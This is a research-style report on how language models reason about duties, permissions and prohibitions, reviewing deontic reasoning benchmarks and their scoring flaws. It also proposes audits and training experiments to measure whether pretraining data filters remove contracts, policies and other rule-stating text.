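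## How well models handle obligations, permissions and prohibitions

How well a model handles rules depends on three things. The first is whether it has learned particular rules, such as how much notice a landlord in Leeds has to give. The second is whether it can interpret a rule that someone supplies, such as a clause a tenant pastes into a chatbot. The third is whether it tends to follow rules that apply to its own work, such as a company's ban on giving out customers' addresses.

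The training experiments suggest that filters probably harm models' knowledge of particular rules more than their ability to interpret them. Filters probably matter least for models' disposition to follow rules, which depends heavily on later training, when developers reward models for following instructions.

Most published studies test how well models interpret rules. The prompt usually contains the rule, so a poor result does not show that the model has read too few contracts. The result could have at least four other causes, each of which would produce different errors.

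| Explanation | Errors it predicts |
|---|---|
| Too little rule-stating text in pretraining | Trouble with defined terms, exceptions and words like "notwithstanding", even in short items |
| Weak multi-step reasoning or arithmetic | Errors that grow with the number of steps, whatever the subject |
| Long inputs | Errors that grow with the amount of text, even when the question is simple |
| Later training that rewards compliance | Treating advice as a command, or trusting whatever the prompt supplies |
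| A flawed test | "Errors" that vanish when someone corrects the question, the answer key or the scoring |

### Treating advice as a duty

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday sentences that impose no duty, added words such as "must" and "should", and asked models whether each sentence was deontic. GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences as deontic without such a word and 98% with one. They illustrate the problem with "You should have an umbrella when it rains", which is sensible advice but not an obligation.

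These words also raise people's ratings, but much less. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear obligation), people gave everyday sentences an average of 1.90 without the words and 3.33 with them. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

The question's wording may explain part of this effect. "Deontic" can describe a sentence's language as well as its force, and any sentence with "must" arguably counts as deontic in the first sense. But the effect persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence expressed an obligation, or whether it mandated compliance in all cases.

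Filtering could contribute to this bias, since quality classifiers keep a much larger share of tutorials than of legal notices and so leave models with fewer real duties to contrast with advice. But a model that had learned "must" mainly from tutorials should, if anything, make the opposite error and mistake duties for advice. Training that rewards compliance fits better, because developers write instructions such as "You must flag it as harmful" and want models to obey them. However, Park and colleagues compared different models rather than one model before and after such training. They also reduced the bias by giving models worked examples with explicit reasoning, which suggests that the models could distinguish duties from advice but did not do so by default.

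A similar error occurs with real policies. *PolicyKG* (2026) describes a system that converts an institution's policies into structured rules. Its main model, the small Mistral 7B, recognised 49 of 75 permissions and labelled 22 of the other 26 as obligations. The paper attributes this to the two senses of "may", permission and possibility. This explanation is not very convincing, because a model that read "may" as "might" should have found no rule in the sentence. The errors would fit better with a tendency to see any line of a policy as an obligation.

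### Drawing conclusions from duties and permissions

If models lacked practice with rules in particular, they should reason worse about obligations than about other subjects that follow the same logic. Ozeki and colleagues made this comparison by pairing inferences about obligation and permission with inferences about certainty and possibility, such as the step from "not certain" to "might not". The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

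| Problems | Duties, no examples | Certainty, no examples | Duties, with examples | Certainty, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One premise | 84.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Two premises | 78.3% | 62.9% | 92.3% | 84.0% |

GPT-4o did worse on duties in only one of the four comparisons, and that one is not quite fair because its one-premise problems about duties included three extra patterns that logicians find troublesome. One is the step from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie." This step is valid in standard deontic logic, and models tended to accept it, but the answer key marked it invalid, in line with ordinary intuition.

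Another type of answer often marked wrong seems to reflect a fault in the test. In the answer key, "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health", since whatever is obligatory is also permitted. GPT-4o rejected this inference on the grounds that "can choose to" makes the act optional, which is correct in ordinary English.

Models made clearer mistakes when a problem had two premises and a negation. Suppose that first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student. It would be a mistake to conclude that Mia has no assignments to submit, because another rule may require them. But GPT-4o was even less accurate on two-premise problems about certainty than on those about rules, so the weakness is probably in logic generally and not in reading rules.

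GPT-4o relied on what is usually true. On one-premise problems about duties, it scored 94% when the statements agreed with common sense and 72% when they did not, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". It could therefore make mistakes on contracts with unusual terms.

The selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, gives more direct evidence on whether models find duties especially hard. Each of four cards has a number on one side and a letter on the other, and the visible sides show 7, an even number, D and d. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an odd number on one side has an uppercase letter on the other. The correct choice is 7 and d, because only an odd number paired with a lowercase letter would break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people get this right, and most choose 7 and D.

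People do much better when the rule states a duty, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves." They see that they need to check both the case with blood and the nurse without gloves. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 80 descriptive problems and 80 deontic ones. Every model did better on the deontic problems, by 5 to 45 percentage points. Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 52.5% of the descriptive problems and 97.5% of the deontic ones.

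The models may have done better on the rules about duties because those rules made practical sense, rather than because they used the word "must". The descriptive rules paired numbers and letters arbitrarily. Either way, conditional rules were no harder for these models when they stated an obligation.

Some models found it harder to spot a breach of a requirement than a breach of a prohibition. Llama 3.3 70B selected the card with the breach in every prohibition problem but in only 47.5% of the requirement problems. For OLMo 2 32B, the figures were 100% and 25%. Abe and colleagues attribute this to matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever matches the words of the rule. The card that shows a breach of a prohibition repeats the rule's words, while the card that shows a breach of a requirement shows the opposite, like "no gloves".

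Three of the four models built to reason at length before answering chose the right card every time, for both requirements and prohibitions. The fourth, gpt-oss-20b, found 92.5% of the breaches of prohibitions but 47.5% of those of requirements. The error therefore seems to depend more on how a model reasons than on how many rules its training data contained.

### Applying a statute to a case

Real statutes are longer than a card puzzle and refer to one another. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, immigration appeals, state housing law and airline baggage fees. Each task includes the rules, the facts of a case and a question. In one tax task, the question is whether it follows from the statute that "Alice's total exemption for 2015 under Section 151(a) is equal to $4000." Models either answer directly or write a program in the logic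 language Prolog, which a computer then runs.

In the paper's headline results, from April 2026, the best models got only 44.4% of tax calculations right on the hardest tasks and had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") of only 46.6 out of 100 on the hardest housing questions. The full results include slightly higher scores of 45.8% for tax and 46.8 for housing.

These hard subsets overstate how often models fail, because Dou and colleagues ran three leading models twice on every task and selected as candidates the tasks that a model got wrong in at least one run. Reviewers then removed noisy or ambiguous cases. The tax subset has only 35 calculations, so the 95% confidence interval around 44.4% runs from about 29% to 60%.

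The researchers also classified the errors in the Prolog programs for hard tasks that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt. The table lists the most common error and the average length of the rules in tokens. The error ranges cover two prompting methods.

| Task | Rules, all tasks | Rules, hard tasks | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | 6,118 | 6,118 | Wrong facts, such as filing status (42–52%) |
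| Claims about tax | 6,118 | 6,118 | Wrong rule (47–55%) |
| Baggage fees | 3,626 | 3,626 | Arithmetic or thresholds (75–100%) |
| Housing | 2,219 | 588 | Wrong rule (94–97%) |
| Immigration appeals | 436 | 369 | Wrong rule (43–77%) |

The hard tasks never have longer rules than the rest, so rule length does not explain why they are hard. Weak reasoning or arithmetic is a fairly plausible explanation for why models struggle with baggage fees and tax calculations. The reference programs for the hard tax calculations are 31% longer than those for tax calculations in general, which suggests that the hard ones take more steps.

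Housing is the exception. Its hard questions have much shorter rules and programs half as long as usual, yet models almost always fail by applying the wrong rule or misreading its conditions. Too little rule-stating text in the pretraining data would explain this pattern, but so would a faulty answer key, because competent models are marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. GPT-5.2 scored 17.4 when it answered these questions directly, while random guessing would score about 50 if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Choosing questions that models had already failed would also lower the scores. An independent check of the answers would help show which explanation is right, but the one published audit of DeonticBench left out housing.

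That audit, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026), covers nine benchmarks, including RuleArena, the source of the baggage tasks. RuleArena's rules don't make clear which bags count as complimentary, and in one case the total is $1,019 or $949 depending on which bags are treated as free. In DeonticBench, o3 solved 18.5% of the hard baggage tasks by writing programs without worked examples, and 90.8% with them. The examples may have helped so much because they showed which convention the answer key used.

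### Later scores and a misplaced decimal point

The April scores are already out of date. Two months later, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents on the same hard subsets. The models used commands to search a file containing the statute and could run their own calculations. GPT-5.2 got 30% of the tax calculations right when it answered directly and 60% as an agent. Qwen3.5-397B had the best result, rising from 53% to 77%.

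Smaller models often got worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, perhaps partly because of a ten-minute time limit. Open models exceeded the limit in a quarter of the trials with that agent software.

The gains may have come from helping models find the right provision among 6,000 tokens of tax law, or from giving them a calculator and a chance to check their work, since the experiment changed both at once. Scores also vary a lot between set-ups that sound identical. GPT-5.1, answering directly, got 15.9% of the hard tax calculations right in the April paper and 54.3% in the June one.

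Faulty scoring can distort results even more. LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks, includes calculations from the same family of tax cases. Xiao and Cai found that its scoring program deleted decimal points, so it turned $259,487.13 into 25,948,713 and marked the answer wrong. It also marked zero wrong whenever zero was the correct answer. They fixed both faults and rescored the same answers from three recent models.

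| Model | Correct before the fix, of 96 | Correct after the fix, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 88 |

LegalBench accepts answers within about 10% of the right amount and includes easier cases, while DeonticBench allows an error of only a dollar, so the corrected scores don't show that these models would do as well on the hard subset. But the scores make it unlikely that the models are generally unable to read a tax statute.

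Xiao and Cai also found a LegalBench item that accidentally tested the wrong ability. The task was to judge whether a stated amount of tax followed from the law, but the extract left out the tax rates, so a model would have had to recall them or guess. Missing pretraining text could easily matter for such a question, even if it made no difference to how well models interpret a complete statute.

### Exceptions and longer chains of reasoning

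Exceptions are a better place to look for the effects of missing rule-stating text, because contracts and statutes rely on them so heavily. In the invented clause "Tenants may not keep pets, except cats, unless the cat has damaged the flat," the exception for cats limits the ban, and the condition about damage limits that exception. A reader who misses the condition would wrongly conclude that a tenant may keep a cat that has damaged the flat.

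*From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 2,290 provisions from Chinese and English laws and policies. Models had to mark the parts of each provision and show how those parts connect, including which clause overrides which. The table gives an F1 score for the connections.

| Model | No exception | One exception | Exceptions to exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
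| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that scores fall sharply when exceptions are nested. They report that the fall remains when they compare provisions of similar length, so they attribute it to the depth of the logic, which supports the weak-reasoning explanation. GPT-5.2's results fit that explanation well. For the other two models, however, the first exception lowered scores more than the next layer did. Their scores fell by around 30% with a single exception, which is closer to what we would expect if relevant text were missing from the training data.

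The two explanations are hard to separate here. Exceptions to exceptions take more steps to work out, but they are probably also rare outside legal drafting, so a model trained on filtered text would have had fewer examples to learn from.

The low scores on provisions with no exception suggest that much of the difficulty is in producing the required diagram. The task was also hard for legally trained annotators, who agreed exactly on how the exceptions attached only 66% of the time before they discussed their differences.

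Two models built for legal work, ChatLaw and LawGPT, scored only about 0.05 overall, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues suspect that training the two models for lawyer-like conversation made them less precise, so their low scores are weak evidence about the value of legal text in pretraining.

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems about what people can keep when they go bankrupt, and varies the number of reasoning steps. For example, a rule might protect up to $4,450 of a car's value. Each extra possession makes a problem harder because several may have to share the same allowance. Across 13 models, accuracy fell sharply only when problems required more reasoning steps or the facts included confusing statements.

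Weak reasoning would produce this pattern, but the test could hardly have revealed trouble understanding legal drafting, because Servantez and colleagues removed outside references from the statutes and left out rules that depend on vague standards such as "reasonably necessary". They did this so that every problem had one correct answer.

Newer models may have overcome much of the difficulty. Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of the problems by specifying who owned what and asking for the smallest value that creditors could take. Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B each solved all 69.

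The models' accuracy fell when the prompt also supplied intermediate amounts from the original benchmark, many of which were wrong under the new assumptions. For example, one prompt listed $4,450 of an $8,200 car as protected, although a married couple could claim the allowance twice and protect all of it. With these amounts, Haiku solved only 50 problems, Luna 66 and Gemma 65. Haiku recovered to 68 when the amounts were corrected.

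We would expect a model trained for compliance to trust a figure because the prompt contains it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the 19 problems where obeying the wrong limits would have changed the result, Haiku gave the answer those limits implied only five times.

### Rules that bind the model itself

In all these tests, models reason about rules that apply to somebody else's taxes, luggage or tenancy. Even the agents in *DAR* only looked up rules and applied them to a case, so an agent could score 100% without any tendency to obey rules itself. To test for that tendency, researchers have to give an agent a job and a policy on how to do it, then check whether the agent complied.

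Benchmark scoring is often unreliable. In one task from WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks for agents, the agent must schedule requests with gaps of no more than an hour. Xiao and Cai found that the scoring program allowed gaps of up to 24 hours, so it accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap. In a task from another benchmark, TheAgentCompany, the agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Replies that gave the right totals but the wrong answer about the budget received full marks.

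Xiao and Cai constructed these schedules and replies themselves, so they don't know how often real agents make such mistakes. But the success rates on these tasks don't measure how often agents comply, because an agent can break the rule and still pass.

Even with a reliable check, a broken rule could have two different causes. An agent that leaves a two-hour gap when the limit is one hour may have misread the policy, and training on more text that states rules might help. But if it can correctly explain the limit, the problem is more likely its disposition to follow the rule, and adding contracts to the pretraining corpus would probably do little to change that.

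## How to measure the effect

We cannot tell whether a data filter caused an agent's mistake with a policy by looking at the mistake alone. An audit of what each filter removes can show how filtering changes the corpus, but measuring the effect on models requires an experiment that varies the amount of rule-stating text in pretraining.

### An audit of harm filters as a model

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, asked whether filters meant to remove harmful text also remove mentions of some groups more than others. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people. They ran seven filters over the text and counted the mentions each removed. The table shows four of them. "Post-colonial" is the study's term for people from formerly colonised countries and related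 minorities in the West.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list of obscenities | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| A quality classifier that favours text like Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| A quality classifier that favours pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

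The obscenity list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women at a higher rate, while the quality classifiers removed more mentions of men. Filters with the same purpose also gave different results. A second toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged as harmful. The quality classifiers were more likely to keep a sentence that other filters had flagged as harmful than an average one. The Reddit-based classifier, for example, kept 69% of the flagged sentences, compared with 55% of all sentences.

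An audit of how filtering affects text about rules should test each filter separately, because a filter's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it removes. The audit also depends on developers publishing their filtering pipelines. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers do not release the scripts needed to reproduce their filtering.

Their audit covered only people well known enough to be in the database, and they trained no models. Before they began, they also discarded pages with very few or very short sentences. An audit of rules would need to keep these pages, because discarding them would remove many lists of house rules.

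### Following a rule through the pipeline

The same design could work for rules, with passages in place of names:

1. Draw a random sample of pages from the raw crawl and keep their original HTML.
2. Have people mark the rule-stating passages on each page as a visitor would see it. For each passage, record the kind (contract, site policy, licence, statute or house rules), whether it is prose or a list, and whether it is in the main text or a footer. Mark text about rules separately.
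3. Run the pipeline one step at a time and record which step removes each passage.
4. Report the retention rate of each kind at each step and overall, in tokens, beside the rate for all other text.

The labelling has to come before text extraction, because an auditor who starts from extracted text cannot see the footer notices that the extraction tool has deleted.

To measure the effect of deduplication, the auditor has to look up each sampled page in the hashes for the whole crawl, because almost all of the page's near-copies are outside the sample. If a pipeline like FineWeb's keeps one random document from each cluster, a lease in a cluster of 50 has a 1 in 50 chance of surviving. Counting it as 0.02 of a surviving lease gives a less noisy estimate than recording whether that copy was kept.

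A sample of 103,000 pages would be too small for the later steps. Suppose 0.6% of the pages, or about 600, state rules. If the early steps keep 12% of those and a quality classifier then keeps 5% of what remains, only three or four will be left at the end. The auditor could draw a fresh sample before each step, or use an automatic detector to find likely pages and label a larger share of them. With a detector, the auditor might label every flagged page and one in a hundred of the unflagged pages, then count each labeled unflagged page a hundred times.

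### Why counting "shall" and "must" fails

A word search is the easiest way to detect rules, but it misses many of them, even in contracts. Sancheti and colleagues had annotators go through 23 leases and mark the words that give a party a right or a duty, or that rule one out. The annotators found 383 different expressions. "Shall" made up 44.6% of the marks, but it could create a duty, create an entitlement or deny either one, as in "shall not be required to". About a fifth of the marks had no modal verb, as in "Tenant agrees to pay the rent."

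Sancheti and colleagues also tested a program that combined a list of such words with rules of grammar. When it assigned a type of right or duty to a sentence in a lease, it was correct about 80% of the time, but it found only 47% of the cases. On employment contracts, the figures fell to 65% and 35%. The program would probably do worse on ordinary web pages, where "must" often imposes no duty.

Trained classifiers do better, but each covers only part of the problem.

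The best model that Sancheti and colleagues trained on LexDeMod, their dataset of contract sentences, had an F1 of 0.78 on leases and 0.48 on employment contracts. Much of the drop came from the parties' names, because the model had learned about tenants and landlords. When they replaced those names with random placeholders during training, the score on employment contracts rose to 0.65. The dataset includes only sentences that name a party, so the model gets no training on rules like "No smoking in the bedrooms." A model like this is best used to count duties, permissions and prohibitions in documents already identified as contracts.

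Hosseini, Degeling and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Privacy Policy Detection*, built a detector for privacy and cookie policies in English and German. They included news articles about privacy in the training data so that the detector would learn to tell a policy from text that only discusses one. The English version has a balanced accuracy of 99.1%, the average of the share of policies it recognises and the share of other texts it correctly rejects. An audit needs the same approach for other rules, with court reports as counterexamples to contracts and tenants' guides as counterexamples to leases.

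The format classifier from Wettig and colleagues can find legal notices across a whole corpus, but it gives each web page only one format, so it would probably label a software manual that ends with a licence as documentation. Wettig and colleagues tested the classifier against labels from Llama-3.1-405B rather than from people, used only the 79% of pages on which Llama was confident, and published no separate accuracy for legal notices. Even on those pages, about 3% of Llama's format labels changed when they shuffled the categories and examples in the prompt. That is five times the share of legal notices in the corpus, although the changes were presumably spread over all 24 formats.

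### Correcting for classifier error

A detector with 99% accuracy can be useless for a rare kind of text. Suppose 300 of 100,000 pages are privacy policies, and a detector recognises 99.1% of policies and rejects 99.1% of other pages. It would find 297 of the policies and wrongly flag about 900 other pages.

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the fraction of rule-stating text that it recognises, and specificity is the fraction of other text that it correctly rejects. If the true share of rule-stating text is p, the share that the detector reports is

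observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the rules it finds and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The table applies it to an observed share of 0.6%, the figure for legal notices before quality filtering, with an assumed sensitivity of 80%.

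| Specificity | True share | Flagged text that really states rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.63% | 83% |
| 99.6% | 0.25% | 34% |
| 99.4% | 0% | 0% |

A drop of 0.3 percentage points in specificity cuts the estimate by more than half. At 99.4% specificity, false alarms alone would account for everything the detector flagged.

The format classifier labelled 0.2% of the text kept by the FineWeb-Edu filter as legal notices. At most 0.2% of that text can therefore be false alarms, so the classifier's specificity there must be at least about 99.8%. If specificity was the same before filtering, the original share of legal notices was between 0.5% and 0.75%. But specificity may have been lower then, because the filter may have removed many of the pages that the classifier mistakes for legal notices. An auditor should therefore check the classifier's labels by hand both before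 and after filtering.

Checking for false alarms takes fairly little work. Among 200 flagged pages, labellers would find about 167 that actually contain rules if specificity were 99.9%, but only 67 if it were 99.6%. Finding the rules that a detector misses takes much more work, because only about one unflagged page in 800 would contain missed rules at a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 80%. Labellers could start with the pages that the detector nearly flagged, as long as they also check a random sample of the rest.

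### An experiment on models

The audit would supply the proportions for a training experiment. Until someone does the audit, legal notices can stand in for rule-stating text as a whole. Wettig and colleagues used a convenient size of set-up, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 28.8 billion tokens. Researchers would build five corpora from the same crawl with the same pipeline.

| Corpus | Rule-stating text | Amount |
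|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0% | None |
| As filtered | 0.2% | 58 million tokens |
| Restored | 0.6% | 173 million tokens |
| Raised | 2% | 576 million tokens |
| Formal control | 0.2%, plus 0.4% formal text that states no rules | 58 million + 115 million tokens |

Every corpus has the same total length, so added rules have to replace other text. Researchers should choose that text at random, or the experiment would also measure the effect of losing, say, tutorials. They should also draw the added rules at random from what the filters deleted, because hand-picked contracts would be a different and probably better source. The corpus that Wettig and colleagues filtered contains 1.2 billion tokens of legal notices, which is enough for even the version with a raised share of rules without repeating any.

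News stories and court opinions that quote rules should stay in all five corpora. The "removed" model can then show how much a model learns about obligations from text about rules alone.

The control set of formal texts is needed because contracts differ from ordinary web pages in style as well as content. Contracts have long sentences, rare words and defined terms, and training on such prose might help a model read any difficult text. The control texts could include surveyors' reports, company histories and statistical bulletins. They should also come from the deleted pages and match the contracts in sentence length, vocabulary and repetitiveness.

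Each corpus needs several training runs with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora with three seeds each. At one billion parameters, the scores of models trained on the same corpus had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. At that upper value, the standard error of the difference in mean score between two corpora with n runs each is 2 × √(2/n) points. With three runs per corpus, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a real difference of 2 points could easily be missed. With eight, it is 1 point, and the 95% margin of error is about 2 points. Eight runs on each of the five corpora would take about 7,300 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip, at the 183 hours per run that Wettig and colleagues report.

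### Three kinds of outcome

The simplest outcome to measure is how well each model predicts contracts and policies that none of the models has seen, using perplexity. These documents should be newer than the crawl, and researchers should exclude any near-copies of training documents. It would help to score the standard wording separately from the words that change a clause's effect, such as "not", "unless" and the length of a notice period, because a model could improve a lot on the standard wording alone.

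**Short deontic items** would test the logic of rules in a sentence or two. For example, "The tenant is not required to insure the furniture" could be followed by "so the tenant may leave it uninsured" or "so the tenant may not insure it". Each item should have a partner with the same logic but no rule, like the problems about certainty that Ozeki and colleagues used. If scores on both improve equally, the model has become better at logic or at reading negations, not at rules in particular. Some items should state unusual rules, so that common sense is not enough to answer them.

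Researchers would then train every model further on the same instructions, in the same order, and ask it to explain clauses and follow simple policies. This test is closest to how people use models, and would show whether later training closes the gap between the models. Researchers should score explaining a policy separately from following it.

### Results that would support or refute each claim

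Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference matters. If the smallest difference that matters is 2 points, a result of "no significant difference" from three runs per corpus would prove very little.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| After correction for errors, the pipeline keeps less rule-stating text than other text | Supports the claim about corpora |
| It keeps at least as much of every main kind | Refutes the claim about corpora for that pipeline |
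| "Restored" beats both "as filtered" and the formal control on deontic items, by more than on their partners | Supports the claim about models |
| "Restored" and "as filtered" differ by less than the chosen margin on deontic items and later behaviour, at several model sizes | Refutes the claim about models, at those sizes |
| "Removed" does worse, but "as filtered" matches "restored" | Models need some rule-stating text, and the filters leave enough |
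| The formal control gains as much as "restored" | Formal prose helps, whether or not it states rules |
| Only perplexity improves | Models learn how contracts are worded, without reasoning better about duties |

Mixed results are quite likely. The audit might find that a pipeline keeps contracts written in prose but removes lists of house rules, which would support the claim about corpora for only one kind of text. In the experiment, "raised" might be the only corpus that helps. That would be a good reason to add contracts but would not show that filtering had done damage.

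### Scores near chance

Small models may fail the deontic items regardless of their training data. Wettig and colleagues found that models with 1.4 billion parameters scored close to random guessing on some benchmark tasks. Yes-or-no questions look especially risky. On BoolQ, which asks such questions about short passages, their model trained on random pages scored 63.8%, while the one trained on pages selected by DCLM-fastText scored 54.4%. They considered the results unreliable and left BoolQ out.

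Probabilities can reveal a difference before accuracy does. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, it still gets the question wrong, but it has learned something. Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which corpus would produce the better model at a larger size, and found that measures based on answer probabilities worked at least as well as accuracy. On five of their ten benchmarks, the raw probability of the correct answer worked better at small sizes than measures that also penalise probability on wrong answers.

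The fairer measure is the gap in probability between a correct continuation and an incorrect one in equally legalistic wording. Raw probability would be misleading because a model trained on more contracts will give a higher probability to familiar phrases such as "the tenant may not", whether they are right or wrong.

Researchers can also choose better tests before training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) evaluated 465 models on 30 benchmarks and compared how far each benchmark separates models (signal) with how much its scores fluctuate during training (noise). Benchmarks with a high signal-to-noise ratio were much better at predicting whether a ranking of small models would hold for large ones. Averaging scores over several checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) also improved predictions. To measure variation between seeds, researchers can run the deontic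 items on the models from *PolyPythias* (2025), which provides ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The results would show how many seeds the main experiment needs.

### Effects that change with scale

A result at one model size may not hold at another. Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking corpora by the performance of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80% of pairwise comparisons at one billion parameters. That accuracy is useful for choosing a corpus, but two corpora that differ in 0.4% of their text would be among the hardest to rank.

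Some effects of filtering reverse in larger models. Mohri and colleagues compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, and longer training showed no sign of changing that. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. A researcher who tests only tiny models could therefore conclude that the deleted text is harmful when larger models would benefit from it.

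Their experiment also tested something different, because they let the unfiltered corpus be larger and trained on each corpus for as long as training helped. Under a fixed token budget, adding contracts displaces other text. They estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl might beat training on a filtered version at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. A run of the proposed experiment would use about 2.5 × 10^20, or one four-billionth of that. For developers with enough compute to train on nearly everything, the fixed budget may exaggerate the harm of restoring contracts.

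The best protection is to repeat the experiment at three or more sizes and see whether the gap between "restored" and "as filtered" shrinks or grows. Because it is often infeasible to retrain for every possible mix, Frauen and colleagues suggest fitting a model that predicts performance from the proportions of a corpus. The four shares of rule-stating text would provide the first data points for such a model, but four points are too few to locate a sharp threshold.

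### Tracing answers back to documents

Attribution methods offer a cheaper source of evidence, because they estimate which training documents affected a particular answer without retraining the model. Some simply search the corpus for passages that match the output. Influence functions go further and estimate how the model would have changed if a document had counted slightly more in training. Let L(z) be the model's penalty on document z, L(t) its penalty on the correct answer to a test item, and ∇ the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a penalty fastest. Giving z a small extra weight ε changes the penalty on the test item by about

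−ε × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where H is a matrix that describes how the training penalty curves around the finished model. If the result is negative, more weight on the document would have made the correct answer more likely. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Wettig and colleagues mention work by Ruis and others that used influence functions to find the pretraining documents that mattered for factual knowledge and for mathematical reasoning.

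The same method could show whether a correct answer about a tenant's duties depends mostly on leases, court opinions or advice pages. It can also score a lease that the filter deleted, because the formula needs only the document's text and the trained model. But it estimates the effect of a small change in a document's weight in the training data. Adding a hundred million tokens of contracts is a much larger change, so researchers would still need a training run to confirm a promising score.

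This work requires models whose training data is public. The DataDecide collection includes 1,050 models with their corpora, and some of those corpora differ only in how strictly a quality classifier filtered them. Researchers could label the corpora with the format classifier, run the deontic items on the models, and check whether scores rise with the share of legal notices. This would require no new pretraining, but a correlation would not establish the cause because the corpora differ in many other ways. The Pythia models, which *PolyPythias* extends, were trained on the Pile, which has a separate collection of court opinions. That separation would make it easier to compare the influence of opinions with that of contracts on ordinary web pages.

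## Ways to correct the loss and what they cost

Developers could make up for the loss of rule-stating text by changing their filters, adding similar text from other sources, or training on rules at a later stage. No published experiment has put filtered-out contracts and policies back into a pretraining corpus and tested what the model gained, so the evidence for every remedy is indirect.

Later filters also limit how much text a fix early in the pipeline can recover. If a quality classifier keeps 5% of legal notices, changing the page rules to let through 100 more adds only about five to the corpus.

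### Exempting policies and contracts from page rules

A developer could identify policies and contracts before applying the page rules and exempt these documents from the rules that damage them, such as C4's deletion of lines containing "terms of use". The developer could find many of these pages by their web addresses, which often end in "/terms" or "/privacy", and use a classifier to look for the rest.

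*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb pipeline to over 1,000 other languages, has a similar exemption for a different purpose. Its team used word lists to remove pages in the wrong language from some of the smaller corpora. Some lists were too strict, so the team kept rejected pages whose web addresses contained a clue to the language, such as its name or code.

Developers could also adjust the limits. For FineWeb's three extra page rules, *FineWeb2* set each language's limits at the values that would remove 10% of the Wikipedia text in that language. The same calculation on a collection of leases and house rules would give limits that most such documents pass.

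A simpler option is to drop a harmful filtering rule entirely. Liu and colleagues examined samples of what C4's end-punctuation rule would remove from their TxT360 corpus. The rule affected more than 16% of documents, many of them acceptable, so they left it out. Dropping the rule helps keep lists of prohibitions in the corpus without anyone having to find them, but it also helps keep lists of advertising keywords.

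Exemptions also let in some junk. Legal notices are so rare that even a detector with 99% accuracy would mostly exempt other pages, though later filters would remove some of them. An exemption from page rules also cannot recover a footer notice that the extraction tool has already deleted.

### Restoring copies after deduplication

Deduplication usually keeps one document from each cluster of near-copies. If the program records each cluster's size, developers can repeat the surviving document during training. *FineWeb2* calls this rehydration.

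In *TxT360*, Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) expanded about 5 trillion deduplicated tokens to more than 15 trillion this way. According to *FineWeb2*, their recipe uses a document 3 times if it had 2 to 5 duplicates, 5 times if it had 6 to 100, 8 times if it had 101 to 1,000, and 10 times if it had more. A policy with 96 copies from successive crawls would appear 5 times, and a template policy with 1,000 copies would appear 8 times.

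Tang and colleagues compared models trained on 1.5 trillion tokens of FineWeb with models trained on the same amount of TxT360, their own weighted corpus, and Liu and colleagues describe the results as strong. But TxT360 also contains court opinions, research papers and other collections that FineWeb lacks, so the repeated copies may not fully explain the results.

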